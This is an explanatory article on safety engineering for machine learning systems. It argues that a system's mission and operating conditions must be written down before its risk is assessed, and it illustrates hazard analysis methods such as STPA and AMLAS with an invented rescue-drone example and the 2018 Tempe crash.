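# Defining the mission of a machine learning system before assessing its safety risk

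## Why a safety judgement needs a stated mission

The mission of a machine learning system is the task an organisation deploys it to do, for whom and where, and the decisions or actions that follow from its output. A test team needs the mission in writing before it can assess safety risk, because the safety of a machine learning model depends on how it is used. Suppose a rescue drone has a camera and a person detector. The same model with the same test scores is acceptable as an aid to search parties who also comb the ground on foot, but not as the only check that nobody is standing below when the drone drops a crate of supplies.

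### Basic terms

A machine learning *model* is a function that developers train instead of writing out step by step like ordinary software. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of examples. A *component* is the model plus the processing around it, such as code that crops the camera image or discards weak detections. The *system* is the whole product with its users. People come to harm through the system, but much of the research on measuring performance concerns the model, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

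*Harm* means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) adapts this definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions of use. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so a rare, catastrophic reactor meltdown and a frequent, less severe car crash both count as risks.

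A detector that answers yes or no to whether an image contains a person can produce four results. An alarm is a true positive if a person is there and a false positive, or false alarm, if nobody is. No alarm is a true negative if nobody is there and a false negative, or miss, if somebody is. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector finds, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and misses. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is the simplest score but can mislead badly. The Department of Defense gives the example of a hypothetical terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless.

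The *base rate* is the share of inputs in actual use that contain the thing to be detected. It belongs to the mission, and precision depends on it. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of empty images that set off a false alarm, and *b* for the base rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty images. Over 100,000 images its results in two places would be:

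| | 1 image in 10 shows a person | 1 image in 1,000 shows a person |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 9,000 | 90 |
| People missed | 1,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 900 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the first, an operator can act on nearly every alarm. In the second, eleven out of twelve alarms are false and an operator may well stop looking at them, yet accuracy is higher. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate in the second setting, more accurate than the real one.

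### From output to harm

Suppose the drone's detector misses a person. The miss harms nobody unless something else happens, such as a search leader crossing the hillside off the map or the drone releasing its crate. The severity of a miss depends on the mission, because the mission determines which of these events can follow, who else is looking, and how long anyone has to notice the mistake. The severity of a false alarm also depends on the mission, since a false alarm sends a tired search party up the wrong valley during a search but only delays the drop during a delivery.

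Frequency works the same way. For misses, a rough estimate of the harmful events to expect in a year is

*N* × (1 − *r*) × *p*.

Here *N* is the *exposure*, the number of times a year that the mission puts the system in a situation where a miss could cause harm, and *p* is the chance that a miss goes uncorrected and causes harm. Testing the model gives an estimate of *r*, but not of *N* or *p*. For example, a model with 90 per cent recall might have two uses. In the first, *N* is 20 and *p* is 0.05, so the estimate is 0.1 harmful events a year, or one every ten years. In the second, *N* is 2,000 and *p* is 0.5, so the estimate is 100 a year.

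Even *r* can change with the mission. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans. Training tends to lower the overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, so errors rise where those cases are common. Recall is always measured on a particular set of data, and somebody has to judge whether those data resemble the mission.

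According to the National Academies, no perception model can be free of errors. The signal is ambiguous at a distance or in fog, and training data have gaps and wrong labels, so the system's designers must plan for mistakes. A low average error rate is not enough to judge safety either. Small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, so the Department of Defense wants testers to describe worst-case performance separately from the average. The risk can be tolerable if the worst errors occur in conditions that the mission hardly ever meets, but may not be if they occur at the moments on which the mission depends.

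The acceptable level of risk also depends on how the system is used. Safety engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the *tolerable risk*, the level that society accepts in a given context. According to the National Academies, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted a risk in flying that nobody would accept today. A team therefore cannot determine either the risk or the tolerable risk from the model alone.

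Model tests can still show that one model performs better than another on the same data, or that a model is too poor for any use its makers have in mind. But they cannot on their own support the claim that a system is safe enough, at least for harms that reach people through a particular use. Some dangers of very capable general-purpose models arguably do not depend on any one mission.

### The order of work

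If risk depends on the mission, the mission has to be defined before the risk is assessed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework on that dependence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities and applies across the other three. Organisations establish the context of use and its risks under "Map", analyse and track those risks under "Measure", and deal with them under "Manage".

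An organisation that carries out Map works through five groups of questions:

- What is the system for, who will use it, in what setting and under which laws, and how much risk will the organisation tolerate?
- What kind of task does the model perform, what are the limits of its knowledge, and how will people use and oversee its output?
- What are the expected benefits, what would errors cost, and how wide a scope of application do the system's capability and its context justify?
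- What risks does each component bring, including software and data from other companies?
- How likely and how large is each effect on people, organisations and society?

The answers should be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. NIST's *Map*, the part of its companion playbook that suggests actions for this function, adds that a "no-go" may be the right decision where mapping the risk is too difficult. It also notes that highly accurate systems can cause harm.

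NIST then asks organisations to choose metrics for the risks found in Map, starting with the most significant, and to write down any risk they will not or cannot measure. Under the current framework, which NIST is revising, organisations may perform the functions in any order and should repeat them, though NIST expects most to begin with Map once governance is in place. The order is best read as showing what each function depends on. A team can run a model on test images before anyone has settled the mission, but it cannot yet treat the results as evidence of safety.

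The Department of Defense turned this general scheme into instructions for testers in its February 2025 guidebook. The guidebook is for government teams that test AI-enabled systems during development. It deals mainly with machine learning, since ordinary software testing already covers programs whose rules people wrote by hand. For these teams, Map means establishing the mission context to assess risk. They identify the hazards to guard against, document the developer's choices of training data and model, relate the model's performance metrics to the mission's, and work out what instruments the tests will need.

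The Department of Defense sees a common failure in the step from model metrics to mission metrics. Its hypothetical case is a chemical agent detector that samples the air at intervals. Suppose the contract specification rewards a high probability of detecting an attack. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, and the false alarm rate will tend to rise. Because the specification is wrong for the mission, troops may end up with a detector that meets it but raises too many false alarms to use.

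Older safety practice follows a similar order. In the functional safety assessment that the National Academies describe, engineers analyse hazards, assess the risks and develop mitigations before they specify safety requirements, then design and test against those requirements. In banking, the framework that the US regulator OCC (2026) wrote for its examiners has "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" as its first component and risk classification as its second. Agreement across these fields gives some support for putting the mission first, but it is agreement among experts. The Department of Defense calls its own guidance consensus-based, and its chemical detector example is hypothetical. The case for putting the mission first rests mostly on the argument from harm and exposure, which can be sound without a trial.

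Traditional military testing tended to consider the mission late. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes two kinds of testing. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a product meets its technical specifications and contract terms. In *operational testing*, representative users try to accomplish the mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. For aircraft these were separate phases, and a system that failed the second went back to the first. The committee judged that such a sharp division doesn't work for AI, because fielded models meet conditions absent from their training data and need repeated retraining and retesting. Also, if testers first consider the mission in the operational phase, the developer may already have spent years training the model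 towards the wrong metric. The Department of Defense therefore wants developmental testers involved while the model is still changing and while planners are still writing the *concept of employment*, the description of how people will use the system to carry out the mission.

### Who takes part

No single group knows enough to do this alone. The developer knows what the training process rewarded and where the data came from, and ideally shares both in short documents called model cards and data cards. But in the Department of Defense's view, developers generally cannot decide for themselves which errors are tolerable in which circumstances. User representatives can tell a tester whether a missed target is worse than ten false alarms, and whether a crew at the end of a night shift will still check each alarm.

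Safety engineers trace how an error could lead to an injury. They look for hazards caused by gaps in the training data, and they examine the operators' workload, fatigue and reaction time. The test team designs the tests, reports what the system can and cannot do, and warns the programme manager when the developer's target no longer matches the mission.

An approving authority then decides whether to accept the system for a particular purpose. Under the defence policy that the Department of Defense applies to machine learning models, accreditation is the official finding that a model is acceptable for a specific use. The testers supply evidence for that finding and may or may not have the power to make it. For civilian organisations, NIST adds that those who make a go/no-go decision can listen to everyone with a stake in the system, but the decision should stay independent of their financial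 and reputational interests.

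## Writing down the mission and its operating conditions

A *mission statement* records the use that an approving authority will later accept or refuse. It draws on two other documents, the concept of employment and the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD sets out the conditions engineers designed the system for. Neither document is enough by itself. For example, an ODD can describe the weather and the ground in detail but leave out who acts on an alarm.

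A helicopter pilot searching for a lost walker doesn't need to be told to avoid landing on the person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that military planners traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because humans can infer them, but that the people who design and test an autonomous system need those assumptions in writing. The requirements have to cover which actions the system can take and when each is correct, because an action that is right in some circumstances is often wrong in others. US defence policy also requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which the Department of Defense interprets as a requirement on the concept of employment.

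### What goes into a mission statement

No standard prescribes a single form for a mission statement, but a tester needs ten entries:

1. **Task.** What the system helps people do, in a sentence that its users would recognise.
2. **Users.** Who operates it, with what training, and how busy or tired they are likely to be.
3. **Outputs.** The decision or action that follows from each output, including the absence of an alarm.
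4. **Time available.** How long people have between an output and the moment when nobody can undo its effect.
5. **Intervention.** Who could notice a mistake and correct it, what they can see, and what else they are doing.
6. **People and property at risk.** Everyone and everything that an error could harm, including bystanders.
7. **Operating conditions.** The ODD.
8. **Frequency.** How often each condition occurs in actual use, and where the estimate comes from.
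9. **Foreseeable misuse.** What users may well do with the system although its designers did not intend it.
10. **Exclusions.** The uses and conditions in which nobody may rely on the system, and what people do instead.

Outputs need the most care to write down. If a machine acts whenever the detector raises no alarm, a missed detection directly triggers the action, and a team that lists only the alarms will overlook this.

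The team needs to know what information passes between the machine and the people who use or monitor it, when, and in what form. If a person is the safety monitor, the Department of Defense wants testers to measure how late the information arrives. Monitoring also has to work when that person is overloaded, exhausted or bored. Some people trust a machine too much and others too little, so the concept of employment may have to prescribe training or restrict who can operate the machine.

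Frequencies can come from call-out logs, weather records and interviews. A guess is acceptable if the team labels it as one, because trials can correct it later. Without any frequencies, testers tend to film whatever is easiest.

### One drone, two missions

Suppose a mountain rescue service wants to use its drone's person detector for two missions. All details about the drone, including the figures, are invented.

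| Entry | Mission A: search a hillside | Mission B: clear a landing spot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help to find a missing person on open hillside by day | Check that nobody is on the spot before the drone lands with medical supplies |
| Users | A trained volunteer in a control van, on shifts of up to eight hours | A rescuer on the hill who calls the drone in, with one hour's training |
| If the detector marks a person | The operator reviews the mark, then sends a search party or dismisses it | The drone hovers at 30 metres and checks again after ten seconds |
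| If it marks nobody | Nothing changes: search parties walk every sector anyway | The drone descends automatically |
| Time available | Minutes to review a mark; hours to make good a miss | 20 seconds from the start of the descent to touchdown |
| Intervention | The operator can catch false alarms, and the search parties can catch misses | The caller has an abort button but may be treating a casualty |
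| People and property at risk | The missing person; search parties sent onto steep ground by false alarms | Anyone within 10 metres of the touchdown point; the drone and its load |
| Operating conditions | Daylight; visibility above 2 km; wind up to 10 metres a second; grass, heather, rock and patchy snow; flying height 60 metres | Daylight; wind up to 8 metres a second; open ground with a slope below 10 degrees; people standing, sitting, lying under blankets or walking towards the drone |
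| Frequency | 50 searches a year, 15 of them with patchy snow | 200 landings a year, with a person inside the 10 metres at about 10 of them |
| Foreseeable misuse | The search leader drops a sector because the drone marked nobody there | The caller stops watching after many safe landings, or calls the drone in at dusk |
| Exclusions | Night, fog and dense forest; search on foot only | Night, fog, falling snow, crowds and ground under trees; carry supplies in on foot |

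Filling in the table helps the team before it runs any tests. In mission B, people walk towards the drone and the descent takes 20 seconds. At a normal walking pace, a person covers more than 25 metres in that time, so somebody well outside the circle during the check could be under the drone at touchdown. A single check at 30 metres therefore cannot be enough, however good the detector is.

In mission A, the misuse entry matters because the misuse it describes would make another entry false. "Nothing changes" is true only while search parties walk every sector. Once the search leader starts to drop sectors, nobody is left to catch a miss there, and the service is no longer carrying out the mission it wrote down.

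### Specifying the operating conditions

The ODD comes from automated driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for writing one, ISO 34503, in August 2023. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sorts operating conditions into three categories:

- **Scenery** covers things that stay in place, such as the type, shape and surface of the road, its lanes, signs and junctions, and temporary structures.
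- **Environmental conditions** cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connections.
- **Dynamic elements** cover other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

A British specification from 2020, BSI PAS 1883, provides another taxonomy for automated driving. Teams in other fields can keep ISO's categories and change what goes into them. For the drone, the scenery is the ground cover, slope and trees. The dynamic elements are people, animals and the drone itself, including its height and speed.

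ISO calls for objective boundaries and statements that people can read. A statement can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another. For mission B, the team might include light of at least 500 lux at the ground, exclude falling snow, and allow wind of up to 8 metres a second, but only up to 5 metres a second where the ground slopes by more than 5 degrees. "Good light" would not be an objective boundary, since two testers could disagree about whether a flight at dusk was inside the domain.

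The team must also decide whether the ODD includes conditions that nobody listed. A *restrictive* definition excludes them, while a *permissive* one includes every condition that nobody has excluded. The restrictive form is more cautious for a safety assessment, because a forgotten condition stays outside the ODD until somebody considers it.

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the system will work. No practical ODD covers everything that can happen there, so the system needs further protection, such as a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the ODD. The drone, for example, could climb back to 30 metres and wait. Testers should therefore test the system inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it.

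An ODD may list pedestrians among the road users, while a *scenario* describes how one of them behaves, for example by stepping out between parked cars. Testers build scenarios by combining the ODD with a library of behaviours. If the library lacks a behaviour, testers will not find the gap by checking the ODD, even if the ODD looks complete.

Engineers can write an ODD in a form that software can check. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, did this for the ISO categories in Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software. A template defines each condition and its allowed values, and an engineer fills it in for a particular system. In their example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the engineer must choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic because the template has no default. When they entered a speed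 limit of 31 in a template that allowed at most 30, Pkl rejected it with an error message. Pkl exports a valid ODD as JSON, a text format that other programs can read, and a drawing tool can turn the JSON into a tree diagram for reviewers.

This is a proof of concept, which Skoglund and colleagues judged against their own criteria. They have not yet developed the checks on a running system or the link to tools that generate test scenarios. An automatic check also catches only values that break the template's rules. If the template has no place for pedestrian behavior, an ODD that omits it will pass.

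### Conditions derived from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. They can often give a sensible range for each condition, but they find it much harder to foresee how conditions depend on each other, such as how an aircraft's landing speed varies with weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the domain from records of operation instead.

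Their method treats each recorded state as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as altitude or speed. It then places a bell-shaped function around every point. The function has the value 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state *x*, write α₁(*x*), α₂(*x*) and so on for the values of the *N* functions at *x*. The method combines them into one score, the *affinity*:

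α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)), with *n* = *N*.

If two recorded states each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The new state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the records and choose the share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake, such as 10 per cent. They can also supply states they know are outside the domain, and the method then narrows nearby functions until the affinity at those states is low enough.

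Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They already knew the true domain, so they could check the results. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, it recognised only 59 per cent of the valid states in the vertical test and 46 per cent in the horizontal one. The threshold was set to exclude 10 per cent of new states that resemble the records, but the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

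The method handles gaps inside a domain better than a simple outline around all the data. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical domain, the outline wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent once they supplied the region's points as examples to exclude.

If the records lack some valid states, the domain will be narrower than necessary, which is inconvenient but cautious. The more serious weakness is that records show where a system has operated, whether or not it was safe there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions in the records stay inside the domain unless somebody labels them. Somebody also has to choose which parameters to record. If the log covers only height, wind and light, it won't show that people walk towards the drone.

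Experts should therefore make the final decision on the limits, and the team can use recorded data to check them. If the records contain states outside the written ODD, either the real use is wider than the experts thought or operators are breaking the limits. If the records don't cover part of the ODD, the team has no operating experience there and should plan tests for it. A year of landings might not include a casualty under a foil blanket, but any mountain rescuer would list one. Christensen and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to support expert work, not replace it.

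### Domains that are too broad or too narrow

"Find people outdoors" is too broad to test. Suppose the team distinguishes four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six kinds of ground, five postures and four flying heights. That gives 2,400 combinations. If each test flight covers a different one, 300 flights leave seven-eighths of the domain untested. Testers can recognise an overly broad domain by phrases such as "all weather" or "typical terrain", and by disagreements over whether a particular flight counts. They should narrow the domain or explain why results from one combination carry over to others.

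A domain can also be too narrow for real use. If the team limited mission A to dry summer days, the detector might do very well in tests, but mountain rescuers also go out in winter. Signs that a domain is too narrow include many logged flights outside it, or operators who routinely override its limits because the job requires it. The team could catch this before testing begins by counting how many of last year's call-outs fall outside the draft ODD.

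The Department of Defense gives an example of how too much detail can cause problems. Engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. A ban on touching any object would contradict the order to grasp the tool, so they might list the objects to avoid. But no list can include everything that may turn up in the workspace. Removing every detail as untestable is the opposite mistake, because it leaves the designer with too little information about what the arm must do.

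### Leaving out what people do: the Tempe crash

A domain can set sensible limits on place and weather but omit human behaviour. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

Uber had set operating limits for the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car could drive itself only on routes the company had already mapped, on urban and rural roads but not highways, at up to 45 miles an hour. Uber ruled out heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow, and set no limit on lighting. The car was within these limits when it approached the woman at about 45 miles an hour, on a mapped route and a dry road with street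 lighting.

She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along a lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier report's statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, which is more exact, the software could have predicted her path from her movement if it had continuously recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and dropped the record of her movement each time.

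Uber's staff knew that people cross roads between crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way. Their training covered it. This was a warning sign before the crash, because the company was training operators for an event that its engineers had not properly provided for in the software.

The operator also had little time or opportunity to intervene. When the software recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the software alerted her only after that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. Having to write down how long the operator would have to respond, and what would prompt her to act, would have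 forced the team to consider this design.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Uber's inadequate risk assessment was one of several contributing factors, as was the pedestrian's impaired crossing. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. The crash doesn't prove that a fuller mission statement would have saved the pedestrian. An entry on people crossing away from crosswalks would have given testers a reason to stage such a crossing, perhaps with a bicycle. That test might have exposed the changing classifications, but Uber would still have had to act on the result.

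Mission B could have the same gap. Rescuers who have waited two hours for supplies may well walk out to meet the drone, and limits on wind and slope would not cover that. A tester can check a draft for sentences in which a person does something. If there are none, the team should watch its users at work.

### Revising the mission statement

The design and the use of a machine learning system develop together. According to the Department of Defense, a system's design restricts how people can use it, and repeated changes to a model can also require changes to the concept of employment. Developers may object on these grounds that nobody can fix the mission first.

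But a team can write a provisional mission first, test against it, and revise it based on the results. Suppose version 1.0 of mission B has a single check at 30 metres, and in trials volunteers walk under the drone as it descends. The team then writes version 1.1, which requires repeated checks on the way down and an instruction for callers to keep everyone behind a marked line. The next trials can test whether people stay there.

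Each version of the mission description needs a number, and the record of each change should include the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it. Skoglund and colleagues recommend such a record for the ODD, together with a review of whether each change creates new risks. Testers should attach the version number to each result so that, when an entry changes, they can work out which results still apply and which tests to repeat. The record is also useful after fielding, when a new use may reopen the approval.

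Revising the mission tempts the team to fit it to the test results. If the detector fails in patchy snow, the team can remove snow from the ODD for mission A, and the remaining results will look good. The change is legitimate only if the rescue service stops relying on the drone in snow, which would mean doing without it on 15 of its 50 searches a year. The people who run those searches should agree to the change before the team counts the detector as passing.

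## Finding the hazards and rating their risk

Once the mission statement lists who could be harmed and what each output leads to, the team can work out how the harm would happen. Functional hazard assessment starts from what the system should do. STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the losses people want to avoid. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts from hazards the team already knows and turns them into requirements for the model.

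### Functional hazard assessment

In a functional hazard assessment, the analyst lists the system's functions and asks how each one could be lost or go wrong in each phase of the mission. The analyst then writes down how each failure would affect people and grades the severity. The assessment doesn't depend on what equipment performs each function, so a team can do it before choosing a model.

One function in mission B, the drone landing with medical supplies, is to report anyone near the landing spot. It could go wrong in at least five ways:

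- The camera breaks down and signals a fault.
- The lens fogs up, and nothing signals a fault.
- The detector reports nobody although somebody is there.
- The detector reports somebody although nobody is there.
- The report is correct but late, or gives the wrong position.

A fault signal lets the drone climb away. But a fogged lens gives the same output as an empty landing spot, which is no mark, so the drone descends. In mission A, the hillside search, the operator in the van would probably notice the blurred picture.

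In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) worked on this kind of analysis for the US Navy, using a fictional delivery system. Two robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks and then walk to a single recipient. They follow GPS waypoints until they are close, then a neural network steers them towards the recipient using camera and infrared images. The packages are hazardous, so delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. Some people in the streets look much like the recipient from the side. If the robots carried groceries, the same mistake by the same network might only annoy a customer.

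Functional hazard assessment is most useful at the start of a project, when the team needs a quick ranking of what could go wrong. Its weakness is that the analyst takes the listed functions as correct. In version 1.0 of mission B, the drone checks the landing spot once, at 30 metres. If a rescuer walks under the drone after that check, an accident can happen even though every function has worked as specified. An analyst who asks only how functions fail may never find it.

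### STPA

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method meant to catch such cases, and argues that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled a touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

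The analysis begins with losses. A *loss* is the loss of anything that people with a stake in the system value, such as a life, an aircraft or the mission itself. The team then lists the hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst surroundings. For the invented drone, the list might be:

- **A1.** The search leaves out a sector while the missing person is in it.
- **A2.** A search party is on steep ground where nobody needs it.
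- **B1.** The drone is descending with a person within 10 metres of the touchdown point.
- **B2.** The casualty needs the supplies and the drone has not delivered them.

The list of hazards does not include "the detector misses a person" because Leveson and Thomas treat a component's error as a possible cause of a hazard. They leave such errors until later, since analysts who name components too early tend to overlook other causes. They advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards and against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, which has to specify what unsafe means.

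The team writes a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. For B1, the drone must not descend while anyone is within 10 metres of the touchdown point. The team also needs a constraint for when prevention fails. If somebody comes within 10 metres during a descent, the system must detect this and stop the descent.

Next, the team draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what and what information comes back. In mission B, the caller can start or abort a landing. The flight software commands the drone to descend, hover or climb, and receives information from the detector and the height sensor. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. The diagram can already reveal a flaw, such as the lack of an alert to the caller when the descent begins. Without one, a caller bent over a casualty may not notice the descent in time to press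 the abort button.

The team then looks for *unsafe control actions*, meaning orders that lead to a hazard in a particular context. An order can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

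The description has to include the context, because descending is part of the drone's normal job and an order to do so is unsafe only while somebody is on the landing spot. The same four questions apply to people, so the analysis includes a caller's failure to press the abort button alongside the software's mistakes.

The table below works through four errors for the drone. Each cell gives an unsafe control action and the hazard it leads to.

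| Error | Mission A: search a hillside | Mission B: clear a landing spot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person | The search leader drops a sector while the missing person is in it (A1) | The flight software orders a descent while somebody is on the spot (B1) |
| False mark | The operator sends a search party up a steep gully where nobody is (A2) | The flight software withholds the descent although the spot is clear (B2) |
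| Late mark | The operator calls a search party back to ground it has just left, which usually costs only minutes (A1) | The flight software orders a stop when the drone is too low to stop in time (B1) |
| Operator stops checking | The operator dismisses a true mark or acts on a false one (A1, A2) | The caller does not press abort as somebody walks under the drone (B1) |

A late mark is a nuisance in the search, but it is as bad as a miss in the landing. A false mark in mission B usually errs on the side of caution, unless it keeps supplies from someone who will die without them.

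Finally, the team asks why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a safe order might not take effect. Suppose the drone descends onto an occupied spot. There are several possible explanations:

- The detector missed a casualty under a foil blanket because no training image showed one.
- The detector found the casualty, but the surrounding code discarded the detection as too weak.
- The image was three seconds old.
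- Somebody walked in after the check.
- The software ordered a stop, but the loaded drone kept sinking.

More training images would help with the blanket and perhaps with the weak detection, but the other explanations call for changes elsewhere in the system. Newcomers can get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed form for writing scenarios that also makes gaps easier to find.

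STPA is most useful where software and people share control, as in mission B, and where designers can still change the system. Leveson and Thomas go further, saying that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many others, at a much lower cost. Independent trials would be more convincing, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details of the comparisons.

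*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three machine learning cases (a linear regression, a reinforcement learning system and a generative model) and concluded that the steps need only a few adaptations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using the method for the most capable general-purpose models. Case studies like those three show that analysts can carry out the steps, but not how many hazards the analysts missed.

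### From a hazard to a requirement for the model

A developer can't train a model to satisfy "the drone must not descend while anyone is within 10 metres". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn such a constraint into something a developer can test. AMLAS has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment. Each stage produces part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The first two stages link the hazard to the model.

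The team first traces a chain from a model error to a system hazard. For the drone, the model might give a low score to a person under a blanket. The surrounding code discards the detection, the flight software receives an empty list, and the drone descends onto the person. Hawkins and colleagues call a straight chain like this a simplification, but it requires the team to name the exact output that causes the hazard.

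The team then writes a safety requirement for the component in ordinary language, without mentioning any machine learning technique or metric. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position.

In the second stage, the team translates this into requirements for the model. Some are *performance* requirements. For example, the box the model draws around each pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Position errors must be at most 5 pixels, and accuracy in detecting whether anyone is in a defined area must be at least 0.93. The team also needs *robustness* requirements, for instance that the component recognises people in any pose and throughout the range of lighting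 in the ODD. The numbers are illustrations, and the guidance does not derive 0.93 from any level of risk.

How strict a requirement must be depends on the rest of the system. If a conventional sensor backs up the model, the team can set a looser requirement for the model. In cancer screening, the requirement depends partly on how closely an independent clinician examines each result. But a human check may be weaker than it looks because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer.

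Suppose the drone's detector checks the ground once a second, the software takes another second to react, and the drone takes two seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could then cover up to 5.6 metres in the four seconds it may take the drone to halt. To keep the 10-metre circle clear, the component has to report anyone within about 16 metres of the touchdown point. Hazards A1 and A2 give no such requirement. In the search, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters, but the mark has to be accurate enough for a search party to find the place.

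The calculation assumes that people walk. Someone running at 4 metres a second would cover 16 metres in the same four seconds, and the component would have to monitor the area out to 26 metres. Hawkins and colleagues want such assumptions written down, either in the description of the environment or as an additional safety requirement. The rescue service could, for example, require callers to keep everyone still during a descent.

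The team can check the requirements by asking domain experts to review them, or by building a simulation in which the detector meets them exactly and looking for accidents that happen anyway. If the simulated drone still lands on people, the requirements are wrong and a better detector won't help. Examining the model's outputs closely may also reveal new ways for it to fail, which the team then takes back to the hazard analysis.

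AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk as inputs, so it can't replace the other two methods. A team should use AMLAS after functional hazard assessment or STPA, when it knows the hazards and has to tell developers what to build. AMLAS focuses mainly on models that developers train on labelled examples before use, such as the drone's detector.

### Hazards that the analysis misses

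Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete. Even if they are right, the list covers only the kinds of unsafe action, not the contexts in which they occur. An analyst could ask all four questions and still not think of a foil blanket. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to list every harm that AI systems could cause, because harm can come about in too many ways.

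A team can still be asked to show that its list of hazards is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats completeness as a claim that the safety case has to support. Assessing that claim can involve checking both whether the ODD is complete and whether the hazard analysis covers what can happen inside it. Completeness is easier to argue for the accident categories because they can be general. For example, "a person dies" covers every fatal accident, but it doesn't describe a specific situation that a tester could stage.

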